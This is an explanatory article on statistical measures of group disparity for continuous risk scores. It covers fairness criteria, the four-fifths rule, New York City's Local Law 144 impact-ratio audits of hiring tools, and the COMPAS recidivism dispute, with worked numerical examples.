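# Measuring group disparity in continuous risk scores used for pricing and ranking

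## How group disparity is measured for yes/no decisions, and what a score changes

A risk score is a number that a model gives a person to express the chance, or the expected cost, of an outcome such as repaying a loan, crashing a car or needing expensive medical care. Lenders, insurers, employers and hospitals use these scores to accept or reject people, set what they pay and decide who comes first. A disparity measure is a statistic that compares how groups, such as men and women, fare under the score. Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann (2024), in *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores*, prefer "disparity measure" to "fairness measure" because the statistics only describe a pattern. A large gap may have a good explanation, so someone has to look into its causes before calling it unfair.

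Researchers developed most of these statistics for yes/no decisions, and most of the literature still deals with that case. The same quantity often has three or four names, and Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation". The arithmetic is simple, though, and a small table is enough to show it.

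### Two groups and one yes/no rule

Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of two groups, A and B, and that someone could find out which applicants would repay, including those the lender turned away.

| | A, would repay | A, would default | B, would repay | B, would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 48 | 12 | 24 | 6 |
| Rejected | 12 | 28 | 16 | 54 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that the lender accepts, which is 60% for A and 30% for B. The difference is 30 percentage points. The impact ratio is one group's rate of favourable results divided by the rate of the most favoured group, which here is 30/60, or 0.5.

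Selection rates take no account of who would repay. The true positive rate does: it is the share accepted among people who would repay, 48 of 60 in group A (80%) and 24 of 40 in group B (60%). A creditworthy member of B therefore has a worse chance of a loan than a creditworthy member of A. The false positive rate is the share accepted among people who would default, 12 of 40 in A (30%) and 6 of 60 in B (10%), so the lender's mistakes in the applicant's favour also go mostly to A. ("Positive" here means acceptance. Where a positive result is a warning flag, as with scores that predict crime, a false positive hurts the person instead.)

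The positive predictive value is the share of accepted applicants who repay. In group A, 48 of the 60 people the lender accepts repay, and in group B, 24 of 30 do, so the value is 80% in both groups. A lender accused of bias could cite this to argue that loans to the two groups are equally safe, and that it therefore does not hold B to a stricter standard on average. An applicant from B who would have repaid could cite the true positive rate instead, and both calculations would be correct.

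Most of the yes/no measures belong to one of three criteria.

**Independence**, also called demographic parity or selection rate parity, requires the decision to have no statistical relation to the group. For yes/no decisions, this means equal selection rates across groups, which the lender does not have.

**Separation** requires equal treatment across groups for people with the same true outcome, which means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. This is usually called equalised odds, while equality of true positive rates alone is called "equal opportunity". Both of the lender's rates differ between groups, so it does not satisfy separation.

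**Sufficiency** requires that people who receive the same decision have the same outcome rate in every group. For a yes/no rule, this applies to both acceptances and rejections. The lender meets the requirement for acceptances but not for rejections, since 70% of the rejected members of A would have defaulted, compared with 77% in B.

Perfect prediction violates independence whenever the groups' outcomes differ. A lender with perfect foresight would accept only the 60 members of A and the 40 members of B who repay, and would still have an impact ratio of 0.67. Becker and colleagues therefore conclude that independence is not an intuitive fairness measure in most cases. Their objection assumes that the outcome data are sound. If past discrimination helped to cause the defaults, a perfect forecast of them will carry that discrimination forward, and equal selection rates seem a more reasonable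 target.

A perfect predictor can satisfy both separation and sufficiency. But when prediction is imperfect and the groups have different base rates (the share of each group with the good outcome), no two of the three criteria can hold together.

The measures also require different data. Selection rates require only the decisions. The positive predictive value requires the outcomes of accepted people, which a lender eventually learns. True and false positive rates require the outcomes of rejected people too, but a lender normally never finds out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan. This is one practical reason regulators and auditors so often rely on selection rates.

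### The four-fifths rule

The best-known test for comparing selection rates, the four-fifths rule, comes from American employment law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court applied Title VII to two requirements that looked neutral, a high school diploma and a general intelligence test, because they disqualified Black applicants and employees at a higher rate and had no significant relation to job performance. Lawyers call this kind of discrimination disparate impact. In 1978 four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule.

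Under the EEOC (2024) text in the federal code, agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If the 200 applicants above were seeking jobs instead of loans, the ratio of 0.5 would be well below that threshold. The rule is a presumption with exceptions. A smaller gap may still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. Agencies may also discount a larger gap if it rests on small numbers and isn't statistically significant, or if special recruiting brought in an unusual pool of candidates. They look first at the whole selection process, and if it shows no adverse impact overall, they usually leave its separate parts alone. A test score is often only one of those parts.

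The choice between the ratio and the difference matters when almost everyone succeeds. If an employer accepts 98% of one group and 90% of another, the impact ratio is 0.92, well above the 0.8 threshold. But the rejection rates are 2% and 10%, a fivefold gap. The conclusion can therefore depend on whether the ratio compares acceptance rates or rejection rates.

The rule's legal standing in the United States is now weak. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law, issued the opinion *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). It concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they contemplate liability for unequal effects alone, whatever the employer's likely intent, and so push employers towards decisions based on race. It noted that the guidelines were still in effect, but OPM, the federal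 government's personnel office, has since removed them from its own hiring regulations. The commission's plans projected a final rescission in November 2026, effective in January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. A rescission would remove an official method of proof, but none of these steps repeals the statute. As the National Law Review stresses, Title VII still provides for disparate-impact claims, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring them.

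### A different rule at every cut-off

The lender's yes/no decision was probably based on a numerical score. A model gives each applicant a score S, and the lender accepts everyone who scores above a cut-off s. In this example, scores run from 0 to 100, and high scores are favourable.

Let F_a(s) be the share of group A that scores s or less, and F_b(s) the same share for group B. These are the groups' distribution functions. Each rises from 0 to 1 as s increases and fully describes how that group's scores are spread. The lender accepts everyone who scores above s, so the selection rates are 1 − F_a(s) and 1 − F_b(s). The gap between them, group B's rate minus group A's, is F_a(s) − F_b(s).

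Error rates work the same way within a narrower set of people. Becker and colleagues write Y = 0 for the favourable outcome and Y = 1 for the unfavourable one. Let F_a0 be the distribution function for members of A who repay and F_a1 the one for members of A who default, and likewise for B. The yes/no measures then turn into these gaps, each with group A's figure subtracted from group B's:

| Criterion | Gap at s |
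|---|---|
| Independence (selection rate) | F_a(s) − F_b(s) |
| Separation (true positive rate) | F_a0(s) − F_b0(s) |
| Separation (false positive rate) | F_a1(s) − F_b1(s) |
| Sufficiency (outcome rate at score s) | P(Y = 0 given B and S = s) − P(Y = 0 given A and S = s) |

A yes/no rule has parity on selection rates if the gap between the two groups' rates is zero at the cut-off in use. For the score as a whole, independence holds only if that gap is zero at every cut-off, which is equivalent to the score having the same distribution in both groups.

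Sufficiency differs slightly because s is a person's score, not a cutoff. A score satisfies sufficiency if people with the same score repay at the same rate in both groups. If that rate also equals the probability the score expresses, so that 70% of people with a score of 70 repay, the score is calibrated within groups. On a fine scale, few people share an exact score, so analysts have to sort scores into bands before comparing repayment rates.

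This condition does not guarantee equal positive predictive values after a cut-off is applied. Suppose a perfectly calibrated score has a cut-off of 70, and the accepted members of A all score 90 while those of B all score 75. Then 90% of the accepted members of A will repay and 75% of those of B, although each score means the same thing in both groups. A careless lender can also produce a calibrated score. If 40% of group B repay, the lender could give every member the score 40, which would be calibrated for B but would not separate good borrowers from bad. Becker and colleagues likewise note that a model can give a group's high and low risks the same middling score without violating sufficiency.

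An example with eight people shows how much the cut-off matters. Group A has scores of 10, 20, 80 and 90, and Group B has scores of 40, 45, 55 and 60. Both groups average 50.

| Cut-off | Selected from A | Selected from B | Gap, B minus A | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 75% | 100% | +25 points | 0.75 |
| 30 | 50% | 100% | +50 points | 0.50 |
| 42 | 50% | 75% | +25 points | 0.67 |
| 50 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1.00 |
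| 57 | 50% | 25% | −25 points | 0.50 |
| 70 | 50% | 0% | −50 points | 0.00 |
| 85 | 25% | 0% | −25 points | 0.00 |

At a cut-off of 30, everyone in group B passes but only half of group A does. At 70, half of group A still passes, but nobody in group B does. An auditor who tested only the cut-off of 50 would report perfect parity. The impact ratio also depends on how many people pass, so the same gap of 25 percentage points between the groups' pass rates can give a ratio of 0.75, 0.67, 0.50 or zero.

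The equal averages give no warning of any of this. They come out equal because the gaps in B's favour at low cut-offs cancel the gaps in A's favour at high ones. Adding up the gaps without their signs avoids the cancellation, and leads to the Wasserstein distance, the average distance scores must move to turn one group's distribution into the other's. (With groups of four, no real investigation would get past the question of statistical significance. The eight people illustrate the arithmetic only.)

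### ROC curves and AUC

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how well a score tells good outcomes from bad ones across all cut-offs. Statisticians used it long before anyone applied it to groups. The cut-off starts so high that nobody passes and is lowered step by step. Each step adds a point to the curve, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis.

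In an example with five borrowers, the three who repay score 90, 70 and 40, and the two who default score 60 and 20. As the cut-off falls past 90 and 70, the curve rises straight up to two-thirds, because the lender has accepted two of the three who repay and neither of the two who default. Lowering the cut-off past 60 moves the curve halfway to the right, past 40 takes it to the top, and past 20 takes it to the top right-hand corner. The area under the curve, the AUC, is five-sixths, or about 0.83.

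The area is the probability that a randomly drawn repayer scores higher than a randomly drawn defaulter. The repayer scores higher in five of the six pairs here; the exception is a repayer at 40 and a defaulter at 60. An AUC of 1 means that every repayer outranks every defaulter, and random scores would give 0.5 on average.

A natural test for disparity is to compare the groups' AUCs. If the AUC is 0.83 in group A and 0.65 in group B, the score ranks B's members less accurately. Equal AUCs are much weaker evidence of equal treatment. Subtracting 30 points from every score in group B leaves its AUC unchanged, because the order within the group stays the same, but B's members then clear any given cut-off less often, or at best equally often. Becker and colleagues explain this defect by noting that the same point on two groups' ROC curves generally corresponds to two different cut-offs, while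 a real lender applies one cut-off to everybody.

They also found it in the Adult data set, 32,561 records that researchers commonly use to test models. They trained a logistic regression to predict whether a person's income exceeds $50,000. Comparing the curves within each sex suggested an advantage for women, but women had lower true positive rates and lower false positive rates than men at every cut-off common to both sexes.

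ROC curves need not compare repayers with defaulters. For any two sets of people G and H, the curve takes the cut-off that accepts a share p of H and gives the share of G that the same cut-off accepts:

ROC(p) = 1 − F_G(F_H⁻¹(1 − p))

Here F_H⁻¹ is the inverse of H's distribution function, which maps a share of people to a score. Let G be group B and H be group A from the eight-person example. The curve stays at 0 until half of A is included, jumps to 1 when all of B is included at once, and then stays flat. The area under it is 0.5, since a member of B outscores a member of A in 8 of the 16 possible pairs. So the AUC between the groups, like the two averages, shows no difference. The difference is visible in a plot of the curve, as the jump.

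### A later cut-off, a price or an order

Which of these measures is worth computing depends on how the score is used. Broadly, someone may apply a cut-off to it later, use it to set a price, or use it to rank people.

The company that builds a score is often not the one that acts on it, so the cut-off may be chosen later by someone else. COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, was built by one organisation to support the decisions of others. Its developer cannot compute a single selection rate, because each user may choose a different cut-off. In the eight-person example, even the direction of the gap depends on that choice. If the users' cut-offs all lie in a known range, an audit can concentrate on that range; otherwise it has to cover the whole scale. As in the yes/no case, all that matters is which side of the cut-off a person falls on, so at a cut-off of 30,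 people who score 31 and 99 get the same treatment.

When a score sets a price, people who score 31 and 99 pay different amounts. Suppose an insurer charges $1,000 a year, less $5 for each point of the score. Group A's members pay $950, $900, $600 and $550, and group B's pay $800, $775, $725 and $700. Everyone gets a policy, so both groups have a selection rate of 100% and the impact ratio is a perfect 1. The average premium is also the same, at $750. Neither measure shows that group A's members pay both the two highest and the two lowest premiums.

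Unlike yes/no measures, averages like these depend on the scale of the scores. Squaring each score and dividing by 100 keeps the eight people in the same order, and every decision stays the same if the cut-off moves too (30 becomes 9). But group A now averages 37.5 and group B 25.6. Taking ten times the square root of the original scores also preserves the order, but group B then has the higher average, 70.5 against 65.2. Becker and colleagues give the everyday example of logistic regression, whose output can appear as a probability or as an unbounded linear term. Both express the same assessment of risk, but the gap in averages will differ between them. They warn that a company could exploit this by stretching the parts of the scale where the groups agree and squeezing the parts where they differ. For prices, comparing what people pay is a fairly good defence, because a dollar of premium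 is the same whatever scale the model uses internally.

Pricing also tends to involve outcomes that are not yes or no. A borrower more or less either repays or defaults, but a driver's claims for the year may total $0, $400 or $40,000. True and false positive rates have no direct equivalent there, because there is no "positive" class and the insurer has rejected no one. Separation would mean comparing drivers with the same claims total, but few drivers share one, apart from the many with no claims. Drivers with no claims also vary in risk, since many dangerous drivers get through a year without an accident. Sufficiency adapts more easily. It requires that, among people with the same predicted cost, actual costs average the same in each group. Scores that predict cost also usually run the other way, with high scores being unfavourable.

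When a score is used only to rank people, the size of the gaps between scores again doesn't matter. From highest score to lowest, the eight people are two members of A, all four members of B, then the other two members of A. If there are two places, group A takes both. If there are six, all of B and half of A get in. The person with 80 could fall to 61 and keep second place. But if the member of B with 60 rose to 85, the person with 80 would drop to third without any change in their own score. Under a fixed cut-off or a fixed price formula, one person's result doesn't depend on other people's scores.

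American guidance distinguishes some of these uses. Under the EEOC text, evidence that justifies using a test as pass/fail may not be enough to justify using it for ranking, if ranking has the greater adverse impact. A single score can also serve both purposes. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court considered a promotion exam for firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, the exam determined both which candidates the city would consider and in what order.

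Lenders and insurers commonly use both a cut-off and a price, which can mislead an auditor who looks only at prices. If the insurer in the example refuses everyone with a score of 30 or less, the remaining customers from group A have scores of 80 and 90 and pay $575 on average, while group B's customers still pay $750. Group A looks favoured on premiums alone, even though half its members have no policy.

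## New York City's hiring rule: the impact ratio applied to scores

New York City requires employers to publish impact ratios for hiring software. Much of this software gives each applicant a score and leaves the decision to a recruiter, so city officials had to define the ratio for tools that don't accept or reject anyone. Their first definition compared the groups' average scores. The second, in force since July 2023, compares how often members of each group score above the median. In both, high scores are favourable.

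### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city that they use the tool. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) call it the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

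The statute requires a test of disparate impact by race, ethnicity and sex but gives no formula. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, supplied one in its rules. For tools that select people or sort them into classes, it adopted the impact ratio of selection rates used in the federal guidelines.

DCWP did not adopt the guidelines' threshold of 0.8, or any other minimum. Under this law, an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.3 can publish the figure and keep using the tool. The City of New York states in its FAQ that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". Other anti-discrimination laws still apply. Researchers who study the audits compare the figures with 0.8 anyway.

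### The first draft: a ratio of averages

For tools that output scores, the first draft of the rules, in DCWP's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), used this formula:

impact ratio = average score of the group ÷ average score of the highest-scoring group

The draft rule illustrated the impact ratio with an imaginary employer that scores applicants for "culture fit". The highest group average is 86 and Hispanic women average 47, so their impact ratio is 47/86, or 0.55.

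There is some logic to taking a ratio of average scores, because the ordinary impact ratio is already a ratio of averages. If an employer records each acceptance as 1 and each rejection as 0, a group's average is its selection rate. But the ratio depends on where the scale puts zero. A selection rate of zero always means that nobody was selected, while the zero on a score scale is usually the designer's choice.

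Suppose two groups average 40 and 50, which gives a ratio of 0.8. If the vendor adds 50 points to everybody's score, the averages become 90 and 100 and the ratio rises to 0.9. The gap is still 10 points, every applicant keeps the same rank, and a cut-off raised by 50 points admits the same people. Subtracting 30 points from the original scores would give 10/20, or 0.5. If the scale includes negative numbers, the ratio can be negative, which has no sensible interpretation.

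The ratio of averages also ignores how widely the scores are spread. In the eight-person example (10, 20, 80 and 90 in group A; 40, 45, 55 and 60 in group B), both groups average 50, so both have an impact ratio of 1.0. Yet at a cut-off of 70, nobody from group B is selected.

### The final rule: a ratio of scoring rates

After a round of public comments, DCWP changed the calculation in a second draft in December 2022, and DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* kept the new version. The auditor of a scoring tool must now:

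1. find the median score of everyone in the sample;
2. calculate each group's scoring rate, which is the share of its members who score above that median;
3. divide each scoring rate by the highest group's scoring rate to get the impact ratio;
4. do this separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women;
5. state how many people the calculations leave out because their sex or race is unknown.

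The formula is therefore:

impact ratio = scoring rate of the group ÷ scoring rate of the highest-scoring group

The final rule again uses the imaginary "culture fit" employer, with 168 applicants. Of the 92 men, 54.3% score above the median, and of the 76 women, 44.7% do, so the women's ratio is 0.82, which would pass a four-fifths test. The breakdown by sex and race or ethnicity together would fail, because only 3 of the 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of the 16 Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33.

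Small groups make the ratio unstable. The example includes four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, three of whom score above the median. If the fourth had also scored above it, in place of one of the white men, the highest scoring rate would have risen from 75% to 100%, and the ratio for Hispanic men would have dropped from 1.00 to 0.75 with no change in their own scores. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, but these four men make up 2.4% of the 168 people in the example. In DCWP's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023), the audit firm BABL AI asked for the number of applicants behind each scoring rate, so that readers could judge how uncertain the ratios are. The final rule requires employers to publish that number.

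The scoring rate fixes the first fault of the ratio of averages but not the second. Adding 50 points to every score also raises the median by 50, so the same people stay above it, as they do under any rescaling that keeps applicants in order. But in the eight-person example, the median is 50 and two members of each group score above it, so the impact ratio is 1.0, as it was under the first draft. In effect, the final rule's impact ratio is the ordinary yes/no ratio calculated at the cut-off that admits half of all applicants.

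A median cut-off passes half of applicants, which is more than a hiring process usually selects. In a comment on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the city's web page for the rule, the hospital group NYU Langone Health reported 368,536 applications for 12,796 posted positions in one year, or about 29 for each. An employer may let many more people through the first screen than it hires, but the impact ratio depends on how strict the cut-off is, even when the groups' scores are equally spread. Suppose two groups of equal size have bell-shaped score distributions with averages that differ by a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread). About 54% of the higher group and 46% of the lower group score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. If only the top tenth of all applicants pass, the ratio is about 0.70, and if only 1 in 29 pass, it is about 0.64.

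Coarse scores can also make the impact ratio undefined. If more than half of the applicants receive the top score, the median is the top score, nobody scores above it, and the ratio is zero divided by zero.

### Tests on constructed and real scores

Holistic AI, a London firm that sells these audits, warned DCWP in January 2023 that the measure could be misleading for distributions with two peaks. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) set out the full argument in *Local Law 144*. They all worked for the firm, which stands to gain from more elaborate audits, but anyone can check their constructed examples.

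In the first example, both groups have bell-shaped scores centred on 50, but one group's scores are tightly bunched and the other's are widely spread. In the second, one group's scores cluster around 50 while the other's split into clusters around 20 and 80, much like the eight people's scores. In both examples, the ratio of averages and the ratio of scoring rates stay at 1.0 however much the shapes differ.

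In the third example, each group's scores form two clusters. The lower cluster is around 30 in both groups, but the upper one is around 70 in the first group and 80 in the second. The whole difference lies above the median, so it doesn't affect the scoring rate. If the clusters are tight, about half of the second group passes a cut-off of 75, but almost nobody in the first group does.

To see whether this happens in practice, Filippi and colleagues used data from a recruitment company that had trained ten models to score candidates from 0 to 100. The data included the scores, gender and ethnicity of 77,460 candidates. The company applied a cut-off of 50, so they could compare the ratio at the median with the ratio at that cut-off. They counted people at or above the median, whereas the rule counts only those above it. For each of the 20 combinations of model and attribute, they checked whether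 any group's ratio was on one side of 0.8 at the median and on the other side at the cut-off.

They found four such settings, all of them for ethnicity:

| Model | Group | Ratio at the median | Ratio at the real cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | 0.800 | 0.786 |
| 2 | Asian | 0.799 | 0.912 |
| 3 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.852 | 0.746 |
| 5 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.879 | 0.775 |

In models 1, 3 and 5, the median test missed a ratio below 0.8 at the real cut-off. In model 2, it gave a warning that the real cut-off did not confirm. Model 1 is weak evidence because its ratio at the median is 0.8005, so a tiny change would have removed the disagreement. The disagreements in models 3 and 5 are more serious, but the published tables include no group sizes or significance tests, so chance may account for part of the difference. An audit of model 3 would have raised concern anyway,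 since Black candidates had a ratio of 0.72 at the median. The two cut-offs agreed about every group in the other 16 settings, so the median can mislead in real use but usually didn't in this company's data.

The ratio of averages did much worse. It never fell below 0.84 in these four settings, even though Black candidates had a ratio of 0.70 at the real cut-off in model 3.

### The impact ratio curve

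Filippi and colleagues propose calculating the ratio at every cut-off. Let p be the share of all applicants who fail and Q(p) the score that separates them from those who pass. For a group g, the impact ratio at that point is:

R_g(p) = share of g scoring Q(p) or more ÷ highest such share in any group

Plotting R_g(p) against p gives the impact ratio curve. The curve starts at 1, where everybody passes, and its height at p = 0.5 is the figure that the city's rule requires. Two numbers summarize the curve. The first is the area under it, which is the average of R_g(p) over all values of p and is unrelated to the AUC of a ROC curve. The second is the share of cut-offs, or values of p, at which R_g(p) is at least 0.8.

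Both numbers are 1 if the groups have identical distributions. Filippi and colleagues treat a value below 0.8 on either one as a warning, but they admit there is no perfect way to choose the threshold.

For the eight people, the curve has eight steps of equal width:

| Number rejected | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio for A | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
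| Ratio for B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The area is 0.86 for group A and 0.69 for group B, so only B falls below 0.8. The share of cut-offs that pass is 0.625 for both groups, so both fall below 0.8. Either result improves on the 1.0 that the city's two formulas give.

They differ because the same gap in selection rates gives a lower ratio when few people pass. A 50-point gap gives a ratio of 0.50 for A when two people are rejected, but zero for B when six are rejected. The area therefore gives more weight to a gap at strict cut-offs than to an equal gap at lenient ones. That may suit hiring, where strict cut-offs are common, but it results from the arithmetic of ratios, not from a judgement about which cut-offs matter. Averaging the absolute gaps, as Becker and colleagues propose, gives equal gaps the same weight at strict and lenient cut-offs.

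Neither summary reliably matched the result at the real cut-off in the company's data. For candidates of two or more ethnicities, the area was 0.83 in model 3 and 0.84 in model 5, so it missed the same two cases as the median. The share of cut-offs that pass was 0.65 and 0.66 in those cases, so it flagged both. But it also flagged Asian and white candidates in model 2, at 0.50 and 0.79, although both groups had ratios above 0.9 at the real cut-off.

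### When the cut-off is known

The company knew its cut-off was 50, so an auditor could have compared selection rates at that score and ignored both the median and the curve. Filippi and colleagues agree that a score with a known cut-off is better treated as a yes/no decision.

The city's rule sets only minimum calculations, so an auditor may add this comparison, but the rule doesn't clearly require it. On a plain reading, the mandatory calculation depends on whether the tool selects people or scores them. If the software itself removes everyone who scores below 50, the auditor has to report selection rates. If it displays the scores and a recruiter removes the same people, scoring rates may be enough.

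For a single employer with a fixed cut-off, the reply is sound, and nothing in the company's data counts against it.

The sample median works less well as a cut-off when a vendor commissions one audit for many customers. The rule lets auditors pool data from several employers, and an employer that has never used the tool may rely entirely on other employers' data. The employers need not have hired for the same kind of job. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues argue in *Auditing the Audits* (2025) that the sample median is unrealistic because employers set their own thresholds, and that pooling hides those differences. The employers' cut-offs may all differ, and none may be near the pooled median. An employer can also change its cut-off during the year for which an audit is valid. Some recruiters have no cut-off and read down the list until they have enough candidates, so disparity has to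 be measured by list position.

The curve is useful in these cases, especially if the auditor gives some cut-offs more weight than others. Filippi and colleagues used equal weights throughout, but their formulas allow any weights, and they expect realistic ones to improve both summaries greatly. Suppose every employer that uses the tool admits at most the top quarter of applicants. Then only the last two columns of the eight-person table count, and the average ratio is 1 for group A and 0 for group B. To choose such weights, auditors would need to know the employers' cut-offs, which the rule doesn't require anyone to disclose. Auditors can still report results at several cut-offs. Gerchick and colleagues found audit reports that did this for the same tool and data.

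### The rule in use

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, and only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. Part of the reason may be that the rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this test, so a missing audit does not prove a violation. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation.

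Of the 116 audits, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Wright and colleagues that 96% of 386 ratios in 13 reports were above 0.8. Both findings can be true because a single audit can contain more than 20 ratios, so a small share of low ratios can be spread across many audits. The 53% figure covers both selection rates and scoring rates, so it doesn't show how well the median test itself performs.

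Many of the published figures are doubtful for other reasons. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate. Auditors had differed on which groups could serve as the comparison. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing, and the city does not let auditors infer it. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if, for each ratio, all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed that these applicants had the same make-up as the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

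About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records from real hiring, which the rule permits when real data are too scarce. Some auditors generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores have the same expected distribution in every group, so with enough applicants the impact ratio will be close to 1 regardless of how the tool scores real applicants.

Enforcement has been weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed DCWP's work in December 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where DCWP had found one, according to RiskTemplate's guide for employers, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY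 State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that DCWP has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

The calculation appears unchanged. A July 2026 copy of DCWP's page for the rule lists it as adopted, effective 5 July 2023, and shows no amendment, although a separate rulemaking would have its own page. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees and does not change the audit formula. The rule cites the federal guidelines that the EEOC plans to rescind, but it contains its own definition of the impact ratio, so rescinding them would not by itself change what auditors in New York have to calculate.

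## The COMPAS recidivism score: calibration and error rates without a cut-off

COMPAS scores a defendant's risk of a new arrest from 1 to 10, with high scores being unfavourable to the defendant. American courts use it in decisions such as whom to release before trial. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold it, answered that the score was about equally accurate for both races. Much of the argument was about how to convert the ten scores into a yes/no prediction. The dispute also prompted researchers to define measures that need no cut-off, and to prove that these measures conflict.

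### Two categories from ten scores

Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, and searched court and jail records for new arrests within two years. They drew their line between 4 and 5, because Northpointe's own guide said that supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. The results for Black and white defendants were:

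| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Score 1–4, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Score 1–4, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Score 5–10, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Score 5–10, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |

The false positive rate, the share of people with no new arrest who had scored 5 or more, was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. Among people with a new arrest, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had scored below 5. ProPublica based its charge of bias largely on these two gaps.

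*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) recounts that Northpointe argued instead for comparing predictive values, which are calculated among defendants in the same score category. In the table above, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants who scored 5 or more had a new arrest. Among low scorers, the figures were 35% and 29%. The rates are fairly close, though Black defendants had new arrests somewhat more often in both categories.

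The company's other evidence was the AUC, here the probability that a person who reoffends has a higher score than one who doesn't. An earlier Northpointe study had found an AUC of 0.69 for white defendants and 0.67 for Black defendants. ProPublica calculated a similar statistic and got about 0.62 for both. But equal AUCs don't rule out unequal false positive rates at a shared cut-off. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* also objected that the company had smoothed its ROC curves, which should have corners because the score has only ten values, and that the smoothing hid differences between the races.

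Northpointe complained that counting medium scores as "higher risk" inflated the false positive rates. It does, but moving the line doesn't remove the gap:

| Scores counted as higher risk | False positive rate, Black | False positive rate, white | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 5–10 | 44.9% | 23.5% | 21 points | 1.9 |
| 8–10 | 16% | 5% | 11 points | about 3 |
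| None | 0% | 0% | 0 | undefined |

ProPublica called the disparity "starker" at the stricter cut-off. The ratio is larger there, but the gap in percentage points is only about half as large as at the looser cut-off. Becker and colleagues avoid choosing a cut-off by averaging the gap over all of them.

The percentages are less exact than they look, because Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, reported an important mistake in the files on reoffending within two years. The base rates used below come from the same files.

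### What unequal base rates do to the error rates

In ProPublica's table, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a new arrest. For yes/no predictions, an equation discussed in *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) ties such base rates to the measures each side preferred. With p for the base rate, PPV for the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, it is:

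FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The equation follows from the share of the group that reoffends and has a higher score, which is p × (1 − FNR). Multiplying this by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the share that has a higher score and doesn't reoffend. Dividing that by 1 − p, the share that doesn't reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

If COMPAS's higher-risk category had had a predictive value of 61% for both races and had included 65% of future reoffenders of each race, the false positive rates would still have been 44% for Black defendants and 27% for white defendants. Much of the gap that ProPublica found would therefore have remained even if Northpointe had exactly met its own standard of equal predictive value.

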